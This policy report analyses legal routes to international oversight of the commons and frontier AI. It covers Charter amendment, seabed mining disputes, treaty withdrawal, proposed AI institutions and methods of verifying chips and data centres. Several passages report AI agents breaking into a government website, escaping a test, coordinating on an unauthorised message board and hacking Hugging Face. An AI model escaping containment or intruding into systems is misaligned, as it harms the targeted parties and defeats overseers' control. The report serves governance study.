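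SDG Action's *A new trustee for the global commons* argues that Article 85 could allow trusteeship of the global commons because it refers to trusteeship agreements for "areas", not territories. The argument is ingenious but weak, because Article 82 uses the same word for land within a trust territory and Article 77 lists only territories as eligible for trusteeship agreements. A comparison with the UN's Economic and Social Council also weakens the argument. Article 66 requires that council to perform any other functions the Assembly assigns to it, but the chapter on the Trusteeship Council has no such clause.

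Supporters could reply that the Court presumes UN actions to be lawful and that nobody can strike down a resolution. If every government accepted the Council's new role for some years, that practice would become evidence of what the Charter means. But in the WHO case the Court declined to treat a resolution adopted over opposition as proof that the members agreed. Expanding the Council's role without an amendment is therefore safe only when almost no government objects, and in that case an amendment might well pass anyway.

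### For and against

The best argument for reviving the Trusteeship Council is that responsibility is now scattered. On climate alone, SDG Action lists UN bodies in Geneva, Nairobi, Bonn, Montreal and New York. The Council is already a principal organ, alongside the Assembly and the Security Council, and it has experience with reports, petitions and visits. An amended Charter would also bind states that stayed out of a treaty.

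The Trusteeship Council's experience is of limited use because the Charter provides for reports, petitions and visits only in trust territories. Governments would have to write new rules for the high seas or for AI, which is the hardest part of negotiating a treaty. All five permanent members of the Security Council would then have to ratify the amendment.

The five permanent members of the Security Council are also the only remaining members of the Trusteeship Council. Making its membership fair would require amending Article 86 of the Charter, so each of the five would have to ratify the loss of its own privileged position. The United States seems very unlikely to do so for a council that covered AI. Its delegate Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control of the technology, according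 to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

The Trusteeship Council's colonial past is perhaps a greater obstacle politically than legally. Its defenders can say that every territory it supervised left the trusteeship system. Trustees drawn from the most powerful states would still attract suspicion. A new name and an elected membership would ease it, but both require amending the Charter.

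On balance, a new treaty looks better than a revived Council. It takes about as much drafting, no permanent member can veto it, and it can start with the states that are ready to join. An amendment would be worth the extra difficulty only if the body had to bind states that refused to join. Even then, any permanent member among those states could block the amendment by declining to ratify it.

Governments had a chance to choose among these legal routes in 2024, when they negotiated the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming the UN. One World Trust, a British charity, asked them to put the Trusteeship Council in charge of the oceans, the atmosphere, the seabed, outer space and Antarctica, and to hold a conference to review the whole Charter. Any amendments from that conference would have needed the same ratifications as other Charter amendments. The Pact gave the Council no new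 mandate. Governments adopted a declaration on future generations and agreed that the General Assembly would review it in 2028. They also annexed to the Pact the digital agreement that led to the scientific panel on AI, which needed only an Assembly resolution.

The Council has since received one request without any change to the Charter. The Marshall Islands, formerly part of the American-run trust territory, sent it a letter the day before its December 2025 meeting. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair proposed that the Council's president discuss the request with the islands' delegation, and no member objected.

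## Authority over companies and states outside the agreement

A new treaty can start with whichever states are ready to join, but under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it creates no duties or rights for a state that has not consented to it. A treaty's rule can still bind outsiders if almost all states come to follow it because they consider it legally required, which makes it customary law, or if the Security Council imposes it on all states.

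Treaties mostly place duties on governments, so a chemical maker or AI developer that does what a treaty forbids has usually broken no law unless its own government has passed one. An overseer that wants to inspect a private factory depends on the legislature of the country where the factory stands.

### From treaty to factory gate

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this directly. Every member must make the conduct that the Convention forbids to governments a crime for anyone on its territory, and for its own citizens abroad. In Britain, the chain from the treaty to a laboratory runs as follows:

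1. The Convention obliges Britain to control the chemicals on its strictest list, which includes the nerve agent sarin, and to admit inspectors from the OPCW.
2. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes possessing a chemical weapon a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It also forbids anyone to make, hold or use the listed chemicals without a licence.
3. The government grants licences only for permitted purposes, such as medical research, and can attach conditions. A laboratory that ignores them commits an offence.
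4. When the OPCW plans an inspection, a minister signs an authorisation that names the inspectors and describes the area. Within that area they then have the rights of entry in British law that the Convention promises them. Police may help them, and anyone who obstructs them commits an offence.

Factories that make commoner chemicals do not need a licence. Above certain tonnages they must report their output, and inspectors can visit them too.

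A government can weaken this chain when it writes its implementing law. The American act of 1998 requires officials to get a warrant from a judge if an owner refuses entry, and for a challenge inspection they must show probable cause, as police must to search a house. The president may also refuse any inspection that could threaten national security, although the Convention has no such exception. The warrant rule is reasonable because a company should be able to contest a search. But the president's power could cancel the right to carry out a challenge inspection, which is the treaty's strongest right of entry and which no member has yet used. A new treaty should list the exceptions it allows, and a government should count as a member only once its implementing law is in force.

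For AI, much of the national law does not exist yet. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most capable models. Only 22% of the provisions it identified were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the official evaluation bodies had power to act on their findings. The study left out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, and California already has a law on frontier models. But if all twenty jurisdictions joined a treaty now, its inspectors would have very few statutes to rely on.

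### Sponsors and contracts on the seabed

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to explore or mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction needs sponsorship from a member state and a contract with the International Seabed Authority. The sponsor is normally the country where the company is registered. If another state or its citizens effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it as well, though in July 2026 delegates to the Authority were still discussing what "effective control" means.

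The contract makes the company itself answerable to an international body, which is rare. The Authority can fine a contractor, or suspend or end its contract for serious and deliberate breaches. The contractor can take the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. There are 31 active exploration contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*. Seventeen of them are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico that is rich in nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

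One of these contractors, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), is a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. Its sponsor is Nauru, a country of about 12,000 people. Nauru could not have paid for the damage from a large accident, and it wanted to know how much a sponsor might owe. In 2010 the Authority's Council put the question to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which answered unanimously in February 2011.

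The Chamber advised that a sponsor must make its best possible efforts to keep the company within the rules, but does not guarantee that the company will obey. This standard, called due diligence, requires laws that the sponsor enforces, so a private agreement between the government and the company is not enough. The sponsor must take more care where the risk is greater, with more required for mining than for exploration, and the standard can rise as scientists learn more. The sponsor also has direct duties, such as taking precautions even where the science is uncertain and seeing that the company assesses the environmental effects of its work.

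A sponsor is liable for damage only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused the harm. If a sponsor met its duties but its company caused a disaster and went bankrupt, the damage the company could not pay for might go uncompensated, so the Chamber suggested a trust fund to cover it. In general, the Chamber held rich and poor sponsors to the same standard. Otherwise companies would register wherever the rules were weakest, as shipowners do.

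Due diligence is a sensible standard for states that sponsor seabed mining companies, because requiring them to guarantee perfect results would have deterred small states. But a government that earns fees from a single mining company has little reason to be strict with it and may lack the staff to supervise it. Due diligence works best when someone else checks the sponsor, which the International Seabed Authority has rarely done. Its members have been drafting rules for commercial mining since 2014 and still have not finished them.

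### The American challenge

The United States never ratified the Convention. It attends the Authority's meetings as an observer, without a vote, and cannot sponsor a company. Its own statute, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up these licences. In January 2026 NOAA began accepting a single application for both exploration and commercial mining.

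The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). It asked for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, up from 25,000 in its earlier plans. Part of that area is covered by contracts that the Authority had granted to NORI and a Tonga-sponsored sister company. The corporate group therefore held rights from the Authority while asking a non-member for permission to mine some of the same seabed.

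Others followed. By October 2026, companies had sought or obtained American rights to areas equal to about half of what the Authority had set aside for mining in the Zone over 25 years, according to an analysis by the news site Mongabay in The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Some of the claims cover seabed that the Authority holds in reserve to benefit developing countries, and some overlap one another. (The exploration leases that the Trump administration awarded in November 2026 are a separate matter. As Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports, they cover American federal waters.)

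NOAA found in May 2026 that The Metals Company's application met the statute's requirements. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that two conservation groups sued on 30 September over NOAA's certification of the exploration part, complaining that NOAA had kept the supporting studies from the public. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company said on 9 November it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December. Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed on a commercial scale under either system.

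The American legal case for seabed mining rests on the United States not having consented to the international rules on it. JD Supra's *A New Era for Deep Sea Mining* explains that before NOAA issues a licence, it must find that mining would not conflict with any treaty in force for the United States. The Law of the Sea Convention is not such a treaty. President Reagan also declared in 1983 that seabed mining remained a freedom of the high seas, and a state that objects consistently while a customary rule is forming is generally not bound by it.

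Opponents reply that the rule is older than the Convention. In 1970 the United States voted for a General Assembly declaration that the deep seabed was the common heritage of mankind, and that nobody should acquire rights there that were incompatible with the future international system. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, said in 2025 that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

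In *The plume carries no flag*, Mathlouthi (2026) examines which pollution rules apply to mining rather than who owns the nodules. Mathlouthi argues that the duties to prevent harm and to assess it beforehand bind the United States as customary law, partly because of its own practice and its obligations under a 1958 treaty on the high seas. Mining stirs up clouds of sediment that drift beyond any licensed area. These duties are probably the safest legal ground because they do not depend on the Authority's exclusive right to license mining. But a company that took enough care could meet them and continue mining.

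The Authority could act only against the companies that had signed its contracts. In July 2025 its Council told the Secretary-General to demand information from contractors that might be in breach. NORI replied that the decision was unlawful. In March 2026 the Authority's technical commission reported that two contractors needed "specific attention for possible non-compliance", and on 5 June NORI sued. ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) reports that on 18 July the Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process, explain its questions and give NORI reasonable time to answer. The Chamber did not grant NORI's request to suspend the inquiry.

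Two days later the Council extended NORI's exploration contract, which was about to expire. NORI had applied for five more years. Many members treated the extension and the inquiry as separate procedures, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). Nauru welcomed the decision and Greenpeace condemned it. The Council had less freedom than its critics implied, since its technical commission had found that NORI met the criteria for renewal. Still, the Council gave up its best chance to ask for something in return, such as a promise that no company in NORI's corporate group would mine under an American permit.

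Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records that members reaffirmed the Authority's exclusive mandate and discussed asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside that mandate. By then 46 countries supported a moratorium or pause. Members had not settled whether the mining rules should require statements about a parent company's liability. This gap matters because the Authority has a contract with NORI but none with the American subsidiary. An overseer that licenses companies should require the parent to sign the contract too, and should treat it as a breach if any company in the group mines under a licence from a state outside the agreement.

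### Reaching outsiders through members

Companies and states outside an agreement usually need something from its members. The Metals Company, for example, plans to rely on ships and equipment from Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch contractor. Switzerland and the Netherlands both belong to the International Seabed Authority, and Greenpeace (2026) wants governments to stop their own companies from helping. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also forbids members to recognise mining rights acquired outside its system, so a buyer in a member country might have to defend its ownership of the metal in court.

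Trade measures apply the same pressure across a whole industry. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They could exempt a non-member that proved it was obeying the rules, which made the ban easier to defend. The Chemical Weapons Convention has barred its members from trading certain chemicals with non-members since 2000. One of these chemicals, thiodiglycol, is used to make both inks and mustard gas. American chemical companies urged the Senate to ratify the Convention in 1997, partly because they did not want to lose foreign customers.

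Non-members can object that trade bans discriminate against them. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, because the United States had negotiated seriously with only some exporters and had insisted on its own methods. In 2001 the judges accepted a more flexible version. Bans can also hurt those who would join if they could. Taiwan cannot join most treaties because few governments recognise it as a state. The IAEA avoided this problem by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear material under an arrangement that includes the United States, and other bodies could copy that.

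A ban may also push the activity out of sight. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that users who cannot get advanced AI models or chips lawfully turn to smugglers, or to providers in countries with weaker rules. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and proposes combining any restriction with a supervised alternative. A non-member's researchers might, for instance, use monitored data centres in member countries. Some people would still evade the rules, but inspectors would have fewer to look for.

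Members can also set conditions for entering their markets. Under a fisheries agreement in force since 2016, governments must close their ports to foreign vessels that they can prove have fished illegally, including vessels from states that have not joined. This works because a fishing boat has to land its catch somewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether similar conditions would work for AI. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply more paperwork in strict markets. The other is that developers build safety measures into the model itself, so it is cheaper to meet the strictest standard everywhere. The second view seems more convincing for dangerous abilities that a developer removes in training, and the first for reports and risk assessments. Under either view, a developer with a large enough home market can choose not to sell in members'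 markets.

Mutual recognition is a less confrontational approach. European and American regulators accept many of each other's inspections of drug factories, which avoids duplicate visits. An overseer could likewise accept reports from a non-member's national inspectorate, provided the overseer's staff could watch some of the inspections. But a national inspectorate may be lenient with a company its government favors. Aviation authorities around the world relied on the American regulator's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX until two crashes killed 346 people. European officials then insisted on their own review before they let the plane fly again in 2021.

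The Security Council can bind states without their consent. Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, requires every state to make it a crime for terrorists and other private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also guard related materials and control their export. The resolution filled a gap left by the main weapons treaties, which had been written for governments and did not cover every country.

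When the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, Pakistan and others objected that fifteen governments had made law for everyone else, and that the five with vetoes had written rules about other countries' weapons while leaving their own arsenals alone. The Council softened the resolution by letting each state decide what laws were "appropriate", and set up a committee to collect reports. The committee has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. Many countries still have incomplete laws, often because they lack lawyers and customs officers rather than because they object. The Council could adopt a similar resolution requiring every state to pass a law on dangerous AI, which would fill the current gap in national law, but either the United States or China could veto it.

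### Leaving

Members can become outsiders, and most treaties make this fairly easy.

| Treaty | Notice | What the treaty keeps in force |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months, with reasons | No specific duties |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days, with reasons | Duties under other law, such as the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons |
| Law of the Sea Convention | One year | Debts and contracts from the time of membership |
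| Montreal Protocol | One year, after at least four years under its limits | No specific duties |

Under the general law of treaties, a state that leaves an agreement remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member. Collecting what it owes is harder, as the WHO found when the United States left without paying its dues. Requiring a deposit on joining would be more reliable than pursuing a claim after a state leaves.

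A notice period protects the other members only if it is longer than the time a departing member needs to do harm. Three months is too short for a state that already has highly enriched uranium. The period should also restart each time a member gives notice. When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, it claimed that it needed only one more day because it had served the rest of its notice ten years earlier.

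Equipment is the harder problem. A state can buy a reactor while complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then withdraw, which ends its standard inspection agreement with the IAEA. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged exporters to demand a right to take back nuclear material and equipment if a customer left. That right is useful for fresh fuel or unopened crates, but a reactor that has been running for years is hard to remove. Some older IAEA agreements are more practical because they cover particular reactors and last as long as the supplied items are in use. An agreement on AI could treat chips the same way, so that chips a country bought as a member stayed open to inspection after it left.

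An overseer cannot take back the knowledge that a state or company gained under the agreement. Contractors must give the Seabed Authority the data they collect, but they keep what they have learned, and The Metals Company's American application covers seabed that its subsidiaries explored under the Authority's contracts. A founding treaty can at least stop a departing member from using confidential information about others. It should cut off the member's access to files on the day it gives notice, require it to return or destroy its copies, and keep its officials bound by secrecy after they leave. The overseer should keep its own records of the departing state's sites, because they may be the last reliable account available.

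## Proposals for an international AI body

Rules about leaving an AI agreement make sense only if governments have decided what the agreement protects. In 2025 and 2026, governments made several proposals for international work on AI but disagreed about whether countries should share the technology itself or only protection from its dangers.

### What countries would share

Access to an AI model is not a public good in the strict sense, because a developer can charge for it or refuse it, and a government can try to keep it from a rival. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that he would rather not combine American AI work with China's because the United States was far ahead, according to *Mỹ - Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. One customer's use takes little from another's except time on the chips, so economists would call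 access a club good, like cable television. Models that anyone can download are closer to public goods because their developers cannot take them back, which would also make a dangerous one hard to contain.

Protection from accidents and misuse that cross borders better fits the definition of a global public good. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed on 23 September 2026 that an AI agent built by the American company OpenAI had broken into an Australian government website in June and read non-public files. If OpenAI had contained its agent, Australia and everyone else would have been safer without paying for it.

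Containment is a weakest-link good among the companies able to build such systems, since one careless laboratory can undo the others' precautions. An overseer therefore could not safely exclude any developer, though it would have few to watch.

Other kinds of protection depend on where people live. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cites in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Better containment in California would help all these countries, but a country without a response team also needs money and training.

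Some governments and writers think that countries should hold AI itself in common. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that AI was "a shared asset for all humanity", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Damodaran had already called it part of the global commons. Supporters can argue that developers trained their models on writing from around the world, so everyone has some claim to the results. A body based on this view would resemble the International Seabed Authority, with power to license the use of AI and a duty to share the proceeds.

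The comparison with the seabed is weak, because companies own the models and using a model does not use it up. Fu was also attacking American efforts to keep a technological lead, so his argument served China's interests. But his argument does point to a practical problem, because countries without AI laboratories have little reason to join a body that only polices other countries' laboratories. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by paying developing countries to comply. An AI body could likewise offer its members access to models and training in how to test them, without owning the technology itself.

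### The call from Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), available on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. The signatories want companies to test their most advanced models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross defined capability thresholds.

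The signatories did not define any thresholds. Their call is not binding and creates no agency, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The phrase "enable verification" is also cautious, and could mean an institution with its own inspectors or one that only helps national inspectors trust each other's work.

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. Stubb also preferred such an agency within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN's name. Støre hoped the G7 and G20 would take it up as well. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul*, a Romanian report, gives both men's remarks.

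Counts of the signatories vary because people count different things. The 22 names on the official list at the launch were the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including two from Finland. The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 by the next day. In November Gill counted 32 states and the Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at the launch.

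France promoted its own text, the Paris Call for AI Security. In November President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wants to make access to markets conditional on companies accepting its principles. Signatories could then deny market access to a developer that refused, leverage that the Finnish and Norwegian call does not provide.

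### What the existing forums can do

Interest in the subject has grown quickly. By the UN's count, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September debate mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Gill puts the number at 135. Governments could act on this interest in several places, but each lacks something.

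**The UN Scientific Panel** is a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly created to summarise research. In September 2026 it published an account of a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The Panel can report such incidents to every government, but it has to rely on what companies and their victims disclose.

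The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other participants, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). The Mexican report *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* (Noroeste) records that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, later said 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a discussion of AI before. The Dialogue lets these countries state their views, but it cannot adopt binding rules.

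The UN Security Council can bind every state, but on 23 September it only heard a briefing on AI. France, which held the presidency that month, argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain and so falls within the Council's work on peace. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, asked for a common way to define and report AI incidents. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Such a ban seems the most promising subject for the Council, which in 2004 required every state to outlaw private efforts to acquire biological weapons. The United States would probably veto anything broader.

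**The American and Chinese channel.** Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington the following day. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, a phrase from the White House fact sheet quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", while the Chinese government called it the AI dialogue. An ninh Thủ đô points out that neither government had said what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it.

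The channel is valuable because it includes the two countries that stayed out of the September call. A phone call could also reach the right official within minutes, while a committee might take months to meet. But neither side has to prove that what it tells the other is true. Neither has promised to tell anyone else, so Australia would have learned nothing through the channel about the break-in to its own website.

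China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. China presented it as a way to coordinate national rules and help developing countries share in the benefits of AI. It could give these countries models, training and a seat from the start. China did not propose that it inspect developers, and the United States is unlikely to accept oversight from a body based in Shanghai.

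**The Bridgetown summit.** Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Guterres asked governments to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Speaking to reporters at the close, he described the hosts' appeal more modestly, as a call to "begin discussions". The framework would cover common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Gill had said beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

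Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no firm funding in the hosts' closing declaration and no sign of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres also wants a fund, starting at about $3 billion, to help countries build AI skills, but the declaration named no donors. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue both ideas. Gill told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that the next Global Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, followed by a Swiss summit in June and a G20 summit in Manchester in December.

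### Four kinds of institution

Researchers worked out most of the options before governments took an interest. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes bodies to build scientific consensus, set and monitor standards, spread access to the technology, and carry out safety research. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews the literature and sorts the proposals into seven types, including emergency response and enforcement. Most proposals now under discussion fall into four groups.

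| Model | Main work | Precedent | Could it start without the United States and China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Assesses research for governments | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Yes, and the UN already has one |
| Standards and audit body | Writes common standards and checks how national regulators apply them | ICAO, for civil aviation | Yes, but it would miss most leading developers |
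| Inspectorate | Sends its own staff to developers and data centres | IAEA | Only with little to inspect |
| Joint laboratory | Pools money, researchers and computers for safety research | CERN | Yes, if developers let it study their models |

A scientific panel is the easiest body to set up because it requires almost nothing from governments, but a yearly report is slow for a technology that changes every few months. Shorter papers, like the one on the July incident, are probably more useful to governments than the yearly report.

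A standards and audit body would supervise regulators instead of companies. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. ICAO similarly audits aviation regulators, and some governments ban airlines from countries with poor oversight.

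This design leaves lawmaking to each country, and the international staff don't have to examine every model. But it depends on honest national regulators, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed how badly trusting them can go wrong. The trade penalty would also work poorly against the United States, because members could hardly ban American software without hurting their own businesses.

Common standards can be too strict as well as too weak. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American models had more restrictions. A rule that made every model refuse questions about hacking would have left Hugging Face worse off. The body would need to make exceptions for defenders, and someone would have to decide who qualifies.

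An inspectorate could check a company's claims firsthand, which none of the other models can do. It also requires the most from governments, because it needs a right of entry, national laws to support that right, and staff who understand the systems. Few countries have people with those skills outside the companies.

A joint laboratory would produce a best-shot good. A few rich countries could pay for research into controlling AI, and everyone could use the results, as with the physics at CERN. Ho and colleagues warned that such a project might draw safety researchers away from the companies doing the most advanced work, and that companies might refuse to share their models for security reasons. A laboratory could not make developers adopt its findings, so it would complement an overseer, not replace one.

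These bodies need not be part of one organisation. The Panel could keep advising while governments set up a standards body alongside it and gave that body inspectors once enough countries had consented. If one organisation did everything, a government that objected to inspections would have a reason to stop funding the science too.

### Objections to a new body

The United States objects to an international AI regulator. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He wants elected national governments to make the rules and international bodies to share good practice. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he added. Russia's delegate also said that states should decide on controls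 nationally and that talks should proceed by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese report of the meeting.

Kratsios has a point about expertise, since most governments could not evaluate a frontier model today. That is a reason to train evaluators, which Guterres and the signatories of the September call also want. The argument for leaving rules to each nation is weaker when the harm crosses a border. Australian voters, for example, have no vote on how American law treats OpenAI's tests. An audit body would meet part of the American objection by leaving regulation to national governments.

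Washington might still refuse. Trump gathered AI executives in September 2026 to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Other governments could start without the United States and use access to their markets to influence American companies, as Macron suggests. They could set common tests and require companies that sell to them to report incidents. But they could not see models that American companies used only internally, and a serious accident could begin with one of those models.

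Critics also fear that AI companies would gain control of the body meant to oversee them. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke at the Security Council. The next evening, OpenAI's Sam Altman joined Trump and Xi at a White House dinner, along with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. Mottley complained at Bridgetown that small states often get no say in rules that affect them. She wants any government that buys an AI service to have the right to shut it off, and she thinks a company should pay if its AI agent hacks a bank in Barbados.

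Some AI company executives have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. An overseer needs the knowledge of the companies' engineers, but Altman himself argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. The founding treaty should let companies give evidence but not vote. Members should pay the staff from assessed dues, and former company employees should not evaluate their old employers for some years after leaving. These rules would make it harder for companies to turn their greater knowledge into control, though they would not remove that advantage.

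A treaty may also come too late. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that even the IAEA took years to found, and AI could change a great deal in that time. He thinks governments are losing control of the companies that make AI rather than of the technology, and that those companies could carry on undisturbed while diplomats negotiate. He says the European Union and the United States should enforce European legislation and their laws against computer intrusion now, and make developers liable. In his view, the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' recklessness.

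Governments can act before an international body exists. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, and it allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Laws against computer intrusion are less certain to work. Legislators wrote them mainly for people who mean to break in, and a prosecutor might struggle to show that a company intended what its AI agent did during a test. Enforcement in the United States also depends on an administration that prefers self-regulation.

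Existing law cannot reach everyone either, since European officials, for example, have no right to enter a laboratory in California or Shanghai. But strict enforcement at home would help a later treaty, because officials who had already investigated a few escaped AI agents would know what to ask for when negotiating it.

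## A worked design for AI oversight

Governments designing an AI overseer could first decide what inspectors can check, then write the duties to fit. For example, inspectors can check a promise to keep 30,000 chips in a particular building, but not a promise to develop AI responsibly.

### What inspectors could check

| Subject | What a government would declare | Main check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
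| Chips | Number, type, serial numbers and location | Factory and sales records, counts on site | Usable now |
| Data centres | Location, owner, floor plan and power supply | Satellite images, electricity records, visits | Reliable for large sites only |
| Large training runs | Dates, purpose and amount of computing | Power and network records, repeating part of the run | Unproven against a determined cheat |
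| Evaluation results | Tests, scores and conditions | Outside evaluators repeat the tests | Usable, but a reassuring result proves little |
| Incidents | What happened and who was affected | Victims' reports and computer logs | Usable now, where the law requires reports |

Chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine essential to producing them, and three companies make the special memory they need (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Members could record each new chip as it left the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of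 the rest, but that around a million might still be missing.

To check that a chip is where its owner says it is, a trusted computer nearby can send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 150 km of that computer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as highly effective and not intrusive, but export officials do not use it yet.

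Large data centres are hard to hide because they give off so much heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips) draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searches satellite images for such sites, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every smaller one. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a hotel's, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container. An owner who tried to hide a site might succeed even with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors also have to know that a declared building contains nothing undeclared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests copying the IAEA's practice of checking buildings against their plans, which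 could reveal a hidden room full of chips.

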